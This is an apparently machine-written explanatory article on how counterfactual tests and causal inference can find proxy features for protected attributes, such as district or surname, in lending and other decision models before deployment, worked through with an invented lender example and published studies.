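# Counterfactual Testing and Causal Inference for Finding Hidden Proxy Features in Machine Learning Models Before Deployment

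## Why a model can depend on an attribute it never sees

Counterfactual testing and causal inference are two ways to find out, before a machine learning model goes into use, whether its outputs depend on something they should not. A counterfactual test changes one part of an input, leaves the rest alone and compares the outputs. Causal inference starts with a diagram of how the inputs came to have their values and traces an influence through it. Both matter most for models that help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, whose benefit claim an inspector looks into, or which patient a doctor sees first. Some characteristics, such as race or sex, should make no difference to these decisions and are usually called protected attributes.

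Withholding the protected attribute from a model often fails to stop the model from depending on it, because of how such models are built.

### Features, labels and a lending example

A classifier is a function that takes the recorded facts about a case (its features) and returns a guess at something unknown (the target). In the loan example of the textbook chapter *Classification*, the features include credit history and income, and the target is whether the applicant will pay back the loan. Usually, a learning algorithm finds the function by searching for one that takes the features of past cases and returns guesses that match their recorded outcomes (the labels). Most classifiers compute a number (the score) and compare it with a threshold to get a yes or a no.

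The search favours any feature that helps to predict the label. Why the feature predicts it plays no part.

Take an invented lender. Half of its applicants belong to group A = 1 and half to group A = 0, where A is the protected attribute. Some districts of the city are on a list, and N = 1 means that an applicant lives in one of them. That holds for 80 per cent of group A = 1 and 20 per cent of the others. Yearly income in thousands is

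I = 50 − 10A + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with group or district. Suppose that training on old loans has produced the score

S = 40 + 0.5I − 20N,

and that the lender approves anyone who reaches 50. A does not appear in the formula, and the model never receives it.

The groups' scores still differ. Applicants with A = 0 earn 50 on average and a fifth of them live in a listed district, so their mean score is 40 + 25 − 4 = 61. For applicants with A = 1, the mean is 40 + 20 − 16 = 44. The first mean is 11 points above the threshold and the second is 6 below it. Of the 17 points between them, 5 come through income and 12 through the district. Many people would accept a lender that counts income and object to one that counts the address, but the formula does not determine whether either use is acceptable.

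### Deleting the column

Leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs is called fairness through unawareness. US law requires it in credit scoring, according to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course. It is generally not enough to guarantee against discrimination, because other variables can encode group membership. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) traces this finding to work from 2008 and 2010.

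In the lending example, the district column carries most of the information about A, and a guess based on it alone is right four times in five. Real data more often contain many weak clues. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when it was written. One visit is weak evidence of whether someone is female, but a whole browsing history contains hundreds of such clues, and combining them makes the guess more accurate. Suppose that each of many independent features follows a bell curve whose centre differs between two equally sized groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best possible guess at the group is right about 54% of the time with one feature and about 84% of the time with a hundred.

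Redundant encoding means that information about a protected attribute remains in other columns after the attribute itself is removed. If the attribute helped predict the label, a model retrained without it will put weight on the columns that carry the same information. According to *Classification*, when the redundancy is complete, the retrained model is essentially equivalent to the original.

How accurately a protected attribute can be predicted from the other features varies widely between datasets. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained a model to make this prediction on each of seven datasets. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.998 for gender in a collection of chest X-rays and 0.93 for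 gender in Adult, a dataset about incomes, but only 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables, a dataset about employment.

A simulation by Stanford MSE 125 measures the gap between two groups' average predictions with and without the protected column. It uses 5,000 invented people, split equally between the groups. Their outcome depends on an underlying trait, such as the ability to repay, and modestly on the group. A further feature, resembling a postcode, correlates with both. The gap is 0.105 for a model with all three inputs and rises to 0.147 for a model with only the postcode-like feature. The comparison is a little unfair, because the second model lost the ability measure as well as the protected column. Deleting only the protected column would give a gap of roughly 0.04 under the same equations. That is probably closer to the usual case, in which deletion removes part of the dependence and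 how much remains depends on how redundant the other features are.

Researchers have built many methods for removing all trace of the group from a model's features, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a limit on all of them. Under the theorem, every model built on the scrubbed features is fair only if those features have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome. Suppose a share p of one group and a share q of the other have the good outcome. Let G be the distribution of the features among people with the good outcome and B the distribution among the rest. Since G and B must be the same for both groups, the features follow the mixture pG + (1 − p)B in one group and qG + (1 − q)B in the other. These mixtures must be equal because the overall distributions match. If p and q differ, that is possible only when G and B are identical, which means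 the features carry no information about the outcome.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) goes further and argues that demographic information inside a model is not harmful in itself, and that the most accurate and equitable models often need some of it. It warns against models that encode more of this information than accurate prediction requires, as every conventionally trained model in its experiments did. If both works are right, a useful model will usually have access to information about the group, and a tester needs to find out how the model uses it.

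### Three sources of unwanted dependence

A feature that stands in for a protected attribute, as the district does for A, is called a proxy, although the word has several competing definitions. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, describes a real case. Until September 2017, Earnest's scorecard for refinancing student loans included the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a given college default. This rate describes a college and does not record anyone's race. According to the Attorney General, its use made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White ones. Earnest denies the allegations, and paid $2.5 million to settle. People had chosen the scorecard's variables and weights, so a model can contain a proxy even when no learning algorithm was used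 to build it. Federal law has since narrowed. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the revised US credit rule covers neutral criteria only where they are intentional proxies.

A spurious feature, or shortcut, need not be connected to any social group. It predicts the label in the training data for a reason that may not hold where the model is deployed. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, a young technique that maps blood in tissue with laser light and ultrasound. Their scanners were all the same commercial product, but each left its own traces of noise and broken sensors in the images. Even after the team corrected the images, a model could identify without error which scanner had produced each one. The team then trained models to recognise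 peripheral artery disease on data in which disease and scanner were moderately correlated. These models did well on test data with the same correlation and badly when it weakened or reversed. When disease and scanner were perfectly correlated in training, the predictions depended on the scanner alone.

In other cases the features are sound and the problem is the label. A label proxy is a recorded outcome that stands in for the one the designers care about. For example, a health system may use what patients cost as a measure of how ill they are. Arrests are another example. Ceccon and colleagues note that police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans, and a model that predicts arrests well will reproduce the bias. Past decisions can cause a similar problem when they are used as labels. Barocas and Selbst (2016) warned in *Big Data's Disparate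 Impact* that algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers from their data. The Attorney General made a similar allegation against Earnest, saying it had designed a later model at least partly to replicate its earlier lending decisions, which underwriters had been free to override without written rules.

All three could arise at the invented lender. The district is a proxy for A. If one branch used an old application form and also happened to serve riskier customers, the form version would be a shortcut. If the training labels recorded which applicants a loan officer approved, instead of which borrowers repaid, the lender would have a label proxy. The remedies also differ, since dropping the form version may be harmless, but changing the features cannot fix labels that record the wrong outcome.

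Proxies and bad labels make each other worse. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative in the training data, left the test data alone, and measured the gap between groups in the share of actual positives that the model identifies. On Adult, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21 when they relabelled a fifth of those cases, and to 0.55 when they relabelled all of them. On the chest X-rays, it rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and then 0.48. On Folktables, where the features reveal ethnicity poorly, it stayed at 0.05 and then rose only to 0.09. A model can reproduce an error specific to one group only if its inputs reveal who belongs to that group; otherwise the error spreads over everybody. Eight comparisons on seven datasets are limited evidence for this, but the researchers also removed the most revealing features from Adult one at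 a time, and the effect of the false labels shrank as they did so.

### Observing, setting and asking "what if"

A causal graph shows which variables influence which in each of these cases. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. The lending example has four arrows: A → N, A → I, N → S and I → S. There is no arrow from A to S because the formula does not contain A, but two paths connect them, one through district and one through income. A graph becomes a structural causal model when each variable also has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and some noise. The arrows are assumptions, because the lender's files can show that group and district are associated but not that one influences the other.

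The graph has no arrow between district and income either, but the two are correlated because A influences both. Observing a variable therefore differs from setting it. If an analyst sorts the files by district, 80 per cent of applicants in listed districts have A = 1, and their mean income is 42 and their mean score 41. Elsewhere the mean income is 48 and the mean score 64, so the observed difference in score is 23 points. If the analyst instead sets N = 1 in every file, runs the model, and then does the same with N = 0, incomes stay the same, averaging 45, and the mean scores are 42.5 and 62.5. Being in a listed district therefore lowers the mean score by 20 points when income is unchanged. The other 3 points of the observed difference come from the income gap between the two groups.

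Setting N to 1 is called an intervention and is written do(N = 1). It cuts N off from its usual causes, so the arrow from A to N disappears from the graph. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) explain that an ordinary conditional probability describes the people who happen to have a certain value, while an interventional probability describes what would happen if everyone had it.

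Observational data exaggerate the effect in the lender's case, but they can also hide an effect completely, as an invented example from the same survey shows. A school system uses a model to decide which teachers to fire, and the model is suspected of penalising those who started the year with weak classes. In the records, 5.8 per cent of teachers lose their jobs whether their classes were weak or strong, which looks fair. But the wealth of the neighbourhood affects both the class a teacher gets and the chance of dismissal. In rich neighbourhoods, a quarter of the teachers with weak classes are fired, but few teachers there have weak classes, so the overall rate does not reveal this. If every teacher had a weak class, 13 per cent would lose their jobs, compared with about 4.4 per cent if every teacher had a strong one.

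Interventions concern whole populations, but a person who has been turned down wants to know about their own case. In a hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a white applicant got the job, and the question is how likely he would have been to get it had he been non-white. This is a counterfactual question, and it is harder because answering it requires using what is known about this person in the actual world to estimate what would have happened in a world nobody observed.

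A loan applicant with A = 1, an income of 42 and an address in a listed district scores 41, and the lender refuses her. Had she belonged to the other group, her income would have been 52, provided that whatever put her 2 above her group's average income stayed the same. Her file does not show whether she would still have lived in a listed district. If she had, she would have scored 46 and failed again; otherwise, she would have scored 66 and passed. The problem of identification is whether data and stated assumptions are enough to compute such a score, and for counterfactuals they often are not.

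### What a tester has before release

Before deployment, a tester can run the model as many times as needed on historical data and made-up inputs. This is enough for some checks. Comparing the two groups' mean scores of 61 and 44, for example, requires only the formula and old applications that record each applicant's group. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group under a rule that applies to everyone.

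Developers normally measure a model's accuracy on a held-back part of their historical data, but this can miss shortcuts because the held-back part comes from the same place as the rest and contains the same accidental correlations. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from one system and 1.2 per cent of those from the other. The model reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-back images from these two systems, but only 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking the images from the first two systems by source alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and a network could identify the source of more than 99.9 per cent of them.

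To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers built new training sets with rates they chose. When the rates were equal in both systems, the model did about as well on the outside images as on the held-back ones. When they differed roughly tenfold, its score rose on the held-back images, with no such gain on the outside images. A developer with data from only the first two systems would have seen the higher score and thought the model had improved.

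Testers can construct inputs that separate attributes usually found together in the historical data. Running the model twice on the applicant with an income of 42, changing only the district, gives a score of 41 in a listed district and 61 outside one. This works even if the historical data contain nobody quite like her. The two runs show how the district affects the model's score, but not whether people from listed districts really repay less often.

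To judge whether the invented lender's 20-point penalty is deserved, the tester would need loan outcomes, and the model's own decisions have not produced any yet. Past outcomes are incomplete, and more record-keeping would not fix that. Earnest's settlement requires it to keep the default history of each loan that it approved and the applicant accepted, but a refused applicant has no loan and therefore no default history. If the invented lender's officers used to turn away most people from listed districts, its files hold little evidence on whether the penalty was ever deserved.

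## What counts as a proxy and as relying on one

Someone who calls postcode a proxy for race may mean that postcodes reveal race, or that a particular model relies on postcodes because they reveal race. A test that settles the first claim can leave the second unresolved. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compared the meanings in earlier work and broke them down into seven relationships between a feature, a protected attribute and a model's output.

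### Seven relationships

The table applies these relationships to the district in the lending example, where N = 1 means the applicant is from a listed district. In "target unused", "target" means the protected attribute, not the outcome the model predicts.

| Relationship | What has to hold | The district |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The feature reveals the attribute | A guess at the group is right 80% of the time |
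| Proxy use | The feature helps to produce the output | A listed district costs 20 points |
| Target unused | The model does not use the attribute itself | A is not in the formula |
| Bottom-line impact | Outputs are associated with the attribute | Mean scores are 61 and 44 |
| Consequential use | Using the feature causes that association | With the same N for everyone, the gap falls from 17 points to 5 |
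| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the feature because it reveals the attribute | The formula does not settle it |
| Substitution | The model uses the feature because it lacks the attribute | The formula does not settle it |

Tschantz would not call a feature a proxy if it had no capacity at all, and thinks proxy discrimination generally requires use as well. The other relationships strengthen the case but are not necessary.

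Capacity alone is an easy criterion to meet. It is a matter of degree and varies with the population. A feature might be uncorrelated with race across the United States but strongly correlated with it in Atlanta, where most of a model's users are. Capacity also depends on the model's other inputs. For example, the language someone speaks at home predicts whether they are an immigrant much better once the country is known. Tschantz warns that, with so many ways to measure capacity, an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature.

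"Use" also has several meanings. One is influence, where changing the feature alone changes the output. Another is the total effect, which also includes effects on the output through other things the feature changes. The two agree in the lending example because district has no effect on income. If living in a listed district raised a person's income by 40, the higher income would add 20 points and the district penalty would subtract 20. The total effect would then be zero, even though the formula would still penalise the address.

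Capacity-induced use and substitution usually occur together, since training without an attribute puts weight on whatever reveals it. But each can occur without the other. Capacity-induced use can occur without substitution because some learning methods put a little weight on every helpful feature. Such a method might use the district because it reveals the group, and keep using it after the lender added the group to the inputs. Substitution can occur without capacity-induced use when a costly credit report predicts repayment but is unrelated to the group. A lender that needs only a certain accuracy might buy the report because the law forbids it to use the group. The report would then replace the group without revealing it.

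### Proxy use inside the model

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) treats a model as a program made up of internal steps. The program has proxy use of a protected attribute if the result of some step is both associated with the attribute (capacity) and able to change the final output when that result alone is changed (use).

The step and the attribute must each predict the other. Without this condition, nearly every model would meet the definition, because a large enough set of features predicts almost any attribute. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym that has separate changing rooms for men and women. A locker number predicts its user's sex, but sex does not predict the locker number, so the number itself is not a proxy. A step that computes the changing room from the locker number would be a proxy.

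The strict version requires both predictions to be perfect. It clears the lender because predicting the group from the district is wrong one time in five. The relaxed version sets a minimum for the association and another for the influence. The district's influence is large, since anyone who earns at least 20 and less than 60 passes outside the listed districts and fails inside them. But district and group score only 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale that Datta and colleagues use for association, so the verdict depends on where the tester sets the minimum for association.

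Checking only a model's outputs can miss a proxy inside it. In one of their examples, a bank uses zip codes to separate white areas from black ones. It offers loans in the white areas, and also to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. It balances these offers so that they show no association with race, yet a step in the program still sorts people by race and affects the decision.

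Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based purely on the function a model computes can meet four reasonable conditions at once:

- A model that uses the protected attribute directly has proxy use.
- Replacing the attribute with something that predicts it perfectly does not change the verdict.
- Adding an input that the model ignores does not change the verdict.
- A model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute has no proxy use.

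A small example shows the conflict. Suppose that everyone with A = 1, and nobody else, lives in a listed district, and that N records whether a person lives in one. A model that outputs A − N uses A directly, so it has proxy use. Because N predicts A perfectly, replacing A with N should leave that verdict unchanged. But the output is then N − N, which is always zero and doesn't depend on any input. The researchers avoid this conflict by examining the program as written, where N still appears twice. As a result, two programs with identical outputs can receive different verdicts.

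Proxy use does not by itself settle whether anyone has done wrong. Datta and colleagues leave that to human judgement, and give business necessity as one reason for accepting a proxy.

### Why the feature is useful

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, count a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes, at least in part, from that disparity. In Tschantz's terms, this is capacity-induced use.

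Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it suggests a family history of these cancers, so the model discriminates by proxy on genetic information. It probably does not discriminate by proxy on race, although most of the people charged more are African American. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer controlled for genes, but it would still predict them if the insurer controlled for race.

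By the same reasoning, whether using the district is proxy discrimination depends on why it predicts repayment. Suppose a large employer in the listed districts has closed, and people there now default more often whichever group they belong to. The district then predicts repayment in its own right, and the lender has a disparate impact without proxy discrimination. Now suppose instead that applicants with A = 1 have less family wealth, that the files do not record wealth, and that people of the same group and income repay equally well everywhere. The district then helps predict repayment only because it reveals the group. Training could produce the same formula in both cases.

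Prince and Schwarcz would call the second case indirect, because the lender could collect data on wealth and the district would then lose its predictive value. They call a case opaque when there is no data on the missing cause. For example, sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women drive more carefully than young men, and care is hard to measure. In a causal case, the protected characteristic itself produces the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. They consider proxy discrimination by AI virtually inevitable in opaque and causal cases, because a trained model will use whatever stands in for the missing information. This can happen without anyone intending it, so the revised US credit rule, which covers only intentional proxies, would not apply.

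Under the US Federal Reserve's stricter definition, a feature is a proxy only if its predictive power comes entirely from its association with the group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that this ties a feature's status to one prediction task. The objection seems right for a lender that wants to screen features before building a model, but less important for one testing a finished model, which has only one task. The law offers little help in choosing a definition. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test in the United States and proposes comparing decision tools and preferring the one with the least total proxy power.

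### Proxies made of several features

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a simple proxy, which is a single feature, from a complex proxy, which is several features that together reveal a protected attribute. For example, if a boys' school began admitting girls in a certain year and enough women have since graduated, having attended the school is a weak indicator of sex, and so is age. But everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is male.

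The parts of a complex proxy can look harmless on their own. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, imagine that equal shares of women and men own pets, but that pet ownership is correlated with salary among men but not among women. Pet ownership alone then reveals nothing about gender, but combined with salary it reveals more than salary alone does. A lender that checked each feature separately would miss this additional information about gender.

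### Proxies that the attribute does not cause

Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a variable downstream of the protected attribute in a causal graph. The district meets this definition because the lending graph has an arrow from A to N. Chockler and Halpern object that many proxies do not meet it.

Their first example is the religion of an applicant's parents, which is a good predictor of the applicant's own religion but comes before it in the causal graph. Changing the applicant's religion in the graph would therefore leave the parents' religion, and any decision based on it, unchanged. The second example is a bank's system that reads from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion influences which holidays people celebrate, but in the bank's model the holidays are an input with no arrow leading to them, and the designers may not know that the model uses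 them.

The neighbourhood could fail to count as a proxy in the same way. If applicants inherited both their group (A) and their neighbourhood (N) from their parents, the graph would have no arrow from A to N. Setting A would then not change N, even though N would still predict A correctly four times in five.

Chockler and Halpern therefore use a statistical condition. A regulator lists the features, such as salary, that a bank may use even though they correlate with a protected attribute. The remaining features must add no information about the attribute beyond what the allowed ones give, up to some tolerance. If the regulator allows income and the noise in the lending example is symmetrical, an income of 45, halfway between the two group means, leaves both groups equally likely. Learning that the applicant lives in a listed district raises the chance of A = 1 to 80 per cent, so the district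 fails the condition.

The regulator also has to know how the bank computes its inputs. Chockler and Halpern describe a bank that gets permission to use salary and then writes the applicant's gender into the last digit, so that a salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 for a man and 87,321 for a woman.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) makes this reliance on outside knowledge explicit by defining a proxy relative to a stated set of facts about real people. If none of those facts involve the protected attribute, nothing counts as a proxy, so a tester who left such facts out would find no proxies in any model.

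### Spurious dependence

The scanner in a medical image need not stand for any protected attribute, so it falls outside these definitions. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supply one that covers it. Let Z be a factor that an analyst thinks should not matter, and let X(z) be the input that would have arisen had Z been z, with all else the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

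f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A model violates this condition, and so depends spuriously on Z, if its prediction changes when Z does. For example, a model that predicts how helpful readers will find a product review should perhaps ignore whether the review is positive. If changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, the model is not invariant.

Shortcuts and proxies often arise in the same way. Some words in a review reveal whether it is positive but have no effect on how helpful readers find it. If positive reviews get more helpful votes, perhaps because both are common for books, a model trained to predict helpfulness puts weight on those words. It is in effect using them as a proxy for Z, which here is whether the review is positive. Veitch and colleagues trained an ordinary model on Amazon reviews where 30 per cent of positive reviews and 70 per cent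 of negative ones counted as helpful. On test data where those shares were 80 and 20 per cent, the model did worse than chance.

When Z is a protected attribute, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same had the attribute been different. This is not equivalent to the absence of proxy use. A tester looking for proxy use changes one feature and holds the others fixed, whereas invariance concerns a change in the attribute and everything it affects. If the lender deletes the district from its formula, the score still depends on A, because belonging to the other group would change an applicant's income by 10 and the score by 5. Whether that is objectionable depends on whether income is an acceptable basis for the score. A model can also use the parents' religion as a proxy and still be invariant to the applicant's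 own religion.

### Three hard cases

A credit score that differs by group and predicts repayment has the capacity to act as a proxy, models use it, and that use widens the gap between groups. A definition based only on those relationships makes the score a proxy. Such a definition can give odd results, as Tschantz shows with a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The test result is associated with race, but a model that uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia is hardly using it as a proxy for race.

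Prince and Schwarcz's definition works well for the genetic test, and it makes whether the credit score counts as a proxy an empirical question. Insurers use credit data to set premiums, and the data might predict claims by revealing income or race. But Prince and Schwarcz report that much of the available evidence suggests the data measures how careful people are. Chockler and Halpern would have the bank argue business necessity and ask the regulator to allow the score. Sharma says lenders already treat credit scores as acceptable and suggests using the strength of the scores' link to the group as a reference point for other features.

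Strangely, though, allowing a feature can make a system fail a test it had passed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a system that approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, in a population where every woman has a low salary and low impulsivity and every man has a high salary and high impulsivity. The system approves everyone and passes. Once the regulator allows salary, the test changes a woman's gender while holding her low salary fixed. Her impulsivity rises, so the system refuses her and fails the test.

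A feature can reveal the group of only a few people. Suppose that 2 per cent of applicants with A = 1 have belonged to a savings club, and nobody else has. Knowing who belonged raises the accuracy of guessing an applicant's group only from 50 to 51 per cent, but it identifies the members' group with certainty. Sharma therefore measures capacity by a feature's most revealing value or range of values. Under the two-way definition from Datta and colleagues, club membership barely counts as a proxy, because knowing an applicant's group helps little in predicting whether they belonged to the club.

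The law is closer to Sharma here. Weerts and colleagues discuss a British case, *James v Eastleigh*, about a swimming pool that was free for people over the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, but it counted as discrimination because everyone it disadvantaged was a man. An average over the whole group is the wrong measure for a tester who cares about each applicant.

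The lender's files might include surnames, which predict the group well but have no weight in the formula. Surnames then have capacity but no influence, so on most definitions the model does not discriminate through them. Weerts and colleagues describe a less clear case, in which a hiring model gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming. If studying computer science leads people to program for longer, degree subject affects the score indirectly, and a definition based on total effects counts it as used.

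### What each kind of test can establish

If the features can be used to predict the protected attribute, they could serve as a proxy for it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a successful prediction as evidence that proxy discrimination is possible, not a measure of how much occurs in a particular model.

Changing a feature and running the model again shows whether the model uses it, in the sense that the feature influences the output. This is easy for the district, which is one field in a file. It is much harder for a complex proxy such as skin colour in a photograph because, as Weerts and colleagues point out, the tester needs images that differ only in skin colour. Giving every applicant the same district and comparing the groups again shows whether the use is consequential. Testing for proxy use, as Datta and colleagues define it, requires access to the program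 itself.

Comparing the groups' outputs establishes bottom-line impact and can sometimes refute counterfactual invariance. Veitch and colleagues prove that under some causal graphs, an invariant model's predictions must have the same distribution for every value of Z, and that under others, this must hold among cases with the same label. A model that violates the condition for its graph is therefore not invariant, but a model that satisfies it may still give some individuals a different prediction when Z changes, because the condition concerns distributions. A tester needs counterfactual pairs to detect these individual changes, and the reliability of the result depends on the quality of the pairs.

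Why a model uses a feature is the hardest thing to establish. One approach is to train the model with and without the protected attribute, A, and compare the feature's weights. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* describes a draft Colorado insurance regulation that uses this approach. In the lender's model, adding A should take the weight on district to zero if district matters only because of unrecorded family wealth, but leave it at −20 if the cause is the closed employer.

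Tschantz warns that what counts as a proxy also depends on the learning method. Ridge regression tends to split weight among correlated features. It gives a feature a weight of 1 when that feature is used alone, but 0.5 when an equally informative feature is added. Each feature then looks like a proxy for the other, and determining which one is the proxy requires knowledge of the subject.

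## Measuring how much a feature reveals about group membership

Testers usually measure proxy capacity first because they need only data to do it, not a model. Lenders work this way too. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), people who check credit models for discrimination described first checking by eye whether each variable plausibly relates to creditworthiness, then searching for variables "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". There is no agreed threshold for when a correlation is too high, and the common measures put the same relationship on different scales.

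### Averages and what they miss

Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about the group, so it also detects nonlinear relationships. A tester can also train a classifier to predict the group and report its AUC, which works for many features at once. For the invented lender's district, the correlation is 0.6, the mutual information is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1, and the AUC is 0.8. The score of 0.16 on Datta and colleagues' scale is the mutual information divided by the total uncertainty about both variables together.

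These measures all average over everyone in the data, so savings club membership scores low on them even though the club's few members all had A = 1. Membership has a correlation of only 0.1 with the group and an AUC of 0.51.

Sharma compared several measures on synthetic data with 10,000 records, a fifth of them from the group of interest. For one feature, the share of group members rose smoothly with its value. For another, the share was 83 per cent in a narrow band near the middle and about 13 per cent elsewhere. The third feature had a rare value, found in 1 per cent of records, that revealed as much about group membership as the band did.

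| Feature | Correlation | AUC | Sharma's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Narrow band | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Rare value | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Mutual information did better on the band, where it was about half as high as for the smooth rise, but for the rare value it was about a twentieth as high. The AUC for the band understates what a classifier could achieve, because Sharma ranked records by the feature's raw value. A classifier that could score the band separately would reach about 0.70. No classifier could do much better than 0.52 on the rare value, because it affects so few people.

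### The distributional proxy test

The last column comes from Sharma's distributional proxy test (November 2026), which looks for the most revealing part of a feature. The tester divides the feature's values into regions R, finds the share of group members in each, and flags the feature if

max over R of P(A = 1 | X in R) ≥ T.

For a category such as country of birth, each value is a region. For a number such as income, the tester might divide the records into ten equal parts. Regions that are too large hide small pockets where the share is high, while ones that are too small produce false alarms; with one record in each, the largest share is always 1. Even at sensible sizes, the largest of many noisy shares tends to be too high, so Sharma recommends comparing the lower end of an interval around it with T.

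A fixed T would treat groups unequally. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership inside a region are B times the odds in the whole population, where B is how many times more common the region is among members than among everyone else. If the group is half the population, the starting odds are 1, and reaching 95 per cent takes B = 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the group is 3 per cent of the population, the same cut-off takes a B of about 614, so the test would miss nearly every proxy for it. For a group of 80 per cent, 4.75 is enough. Sharma therefore fixes B and lets the threshold depend on the group's share π of the population:

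T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19, T is 0.95 for a group of half the population and 0.37 for one of 3 per cent.

In the lending example, P(A = 1 | N = 1) is 0.8 and the groups are equal in size, so B = 0.8/0.2 = 4. Sharma uses thresholds of 3 and 19, and the test would flag the district at the first but not the second. B measures the same thing when the group is rare. If only 3 per cent of applicants had A = 1, but 80 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the others still lived in listed districts, B would remain 4, although just 11 per cent of applicants from those districts would belong to the group.

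All three features in the table had a true B of 19, which makes T 0.826 for a group that makes up one fifth of the population, but the statistic averaged slightly less. A feature exactly at the limit would therefore usually pass. The lender also chooses the limit. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace company that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

Sharma also ran the test on the Adult income dataset, with B = 19. It flagged "husband" for men and "wife" for women, as it should, and also work in private households, where 94 per cent of the workers were women. The results for race show that mutual information can mislead because it is an average. Birth in the United States had higher mutual information with the Asian-Pacific group than birth in Vietnam, even though only 1 per cent of people born in the United States belonged to that group, compared with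 98 per cent of those born in Vietnam.

The test examines one feature at a time, so it cannot find complex proxies, whose parts reveal the group only in combination.

### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Lenders usually delete a feature they consider a proxy, and lose whatever it contributed to accuracy. Sharma proposes a feature adjuster, a second model that computes a correction from the applicant's other features and adds it to the flagged feature. Training changes the corrections until group members are no longer concentrated in any range of the adjusted feature's values, and a penalty keeps the corrections small. The adjuster needs group labels only during training.

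Sharma tried this on Californian census data, where lacking a high-school diploma had a B of 3.2 for people recorded as "some other race alone". Deleting education lowered the AUC of a model predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version of education had a B of about 1.45 and avoided roughly three quarters of that drop. Adding enough random noise to education to lower B to 1.8 was no better than deleting it.

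These figures describe the adjusted feature on its own. The final model also receives the other features, which were used to compute the correction, so a flexible enough model could undo the correction and recover the original values. Together, the inputs reveal as much about the group as they did before the adjustment.

### When group membership is itself an estimate

The examples so far assume that the tester knows who belongs to the group. US lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race except for mortgages, so they estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then updates the estimate using the applicant's address. Suppose 30 per cent of people with a certain surname have A = 1. An address in a listed district multiplies the odds by 4, from 3:7 to 12:7, which raises the estimate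 to 63 per cent.

The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) says this is unlikely to hold in practice, partly because people may live near relatives who share their surname. The method also needs a table of surnames by race. According to *ℓBISG* (2026), few places have one, so the method is used mostly in the United States.

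*STRATA* (2025) reports an error rate of 15.1 per cent for the method among Florida voters. These errors can make differences between groups look larger or smaller than they are. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used the records of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who report their own race when they register. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for the voter's ZIP code, age and sex, and estimated race with a version of the method that also uses first names. Of the voters who reported being Black, this version classified 65 per cent as Black and 32 per cent as White.

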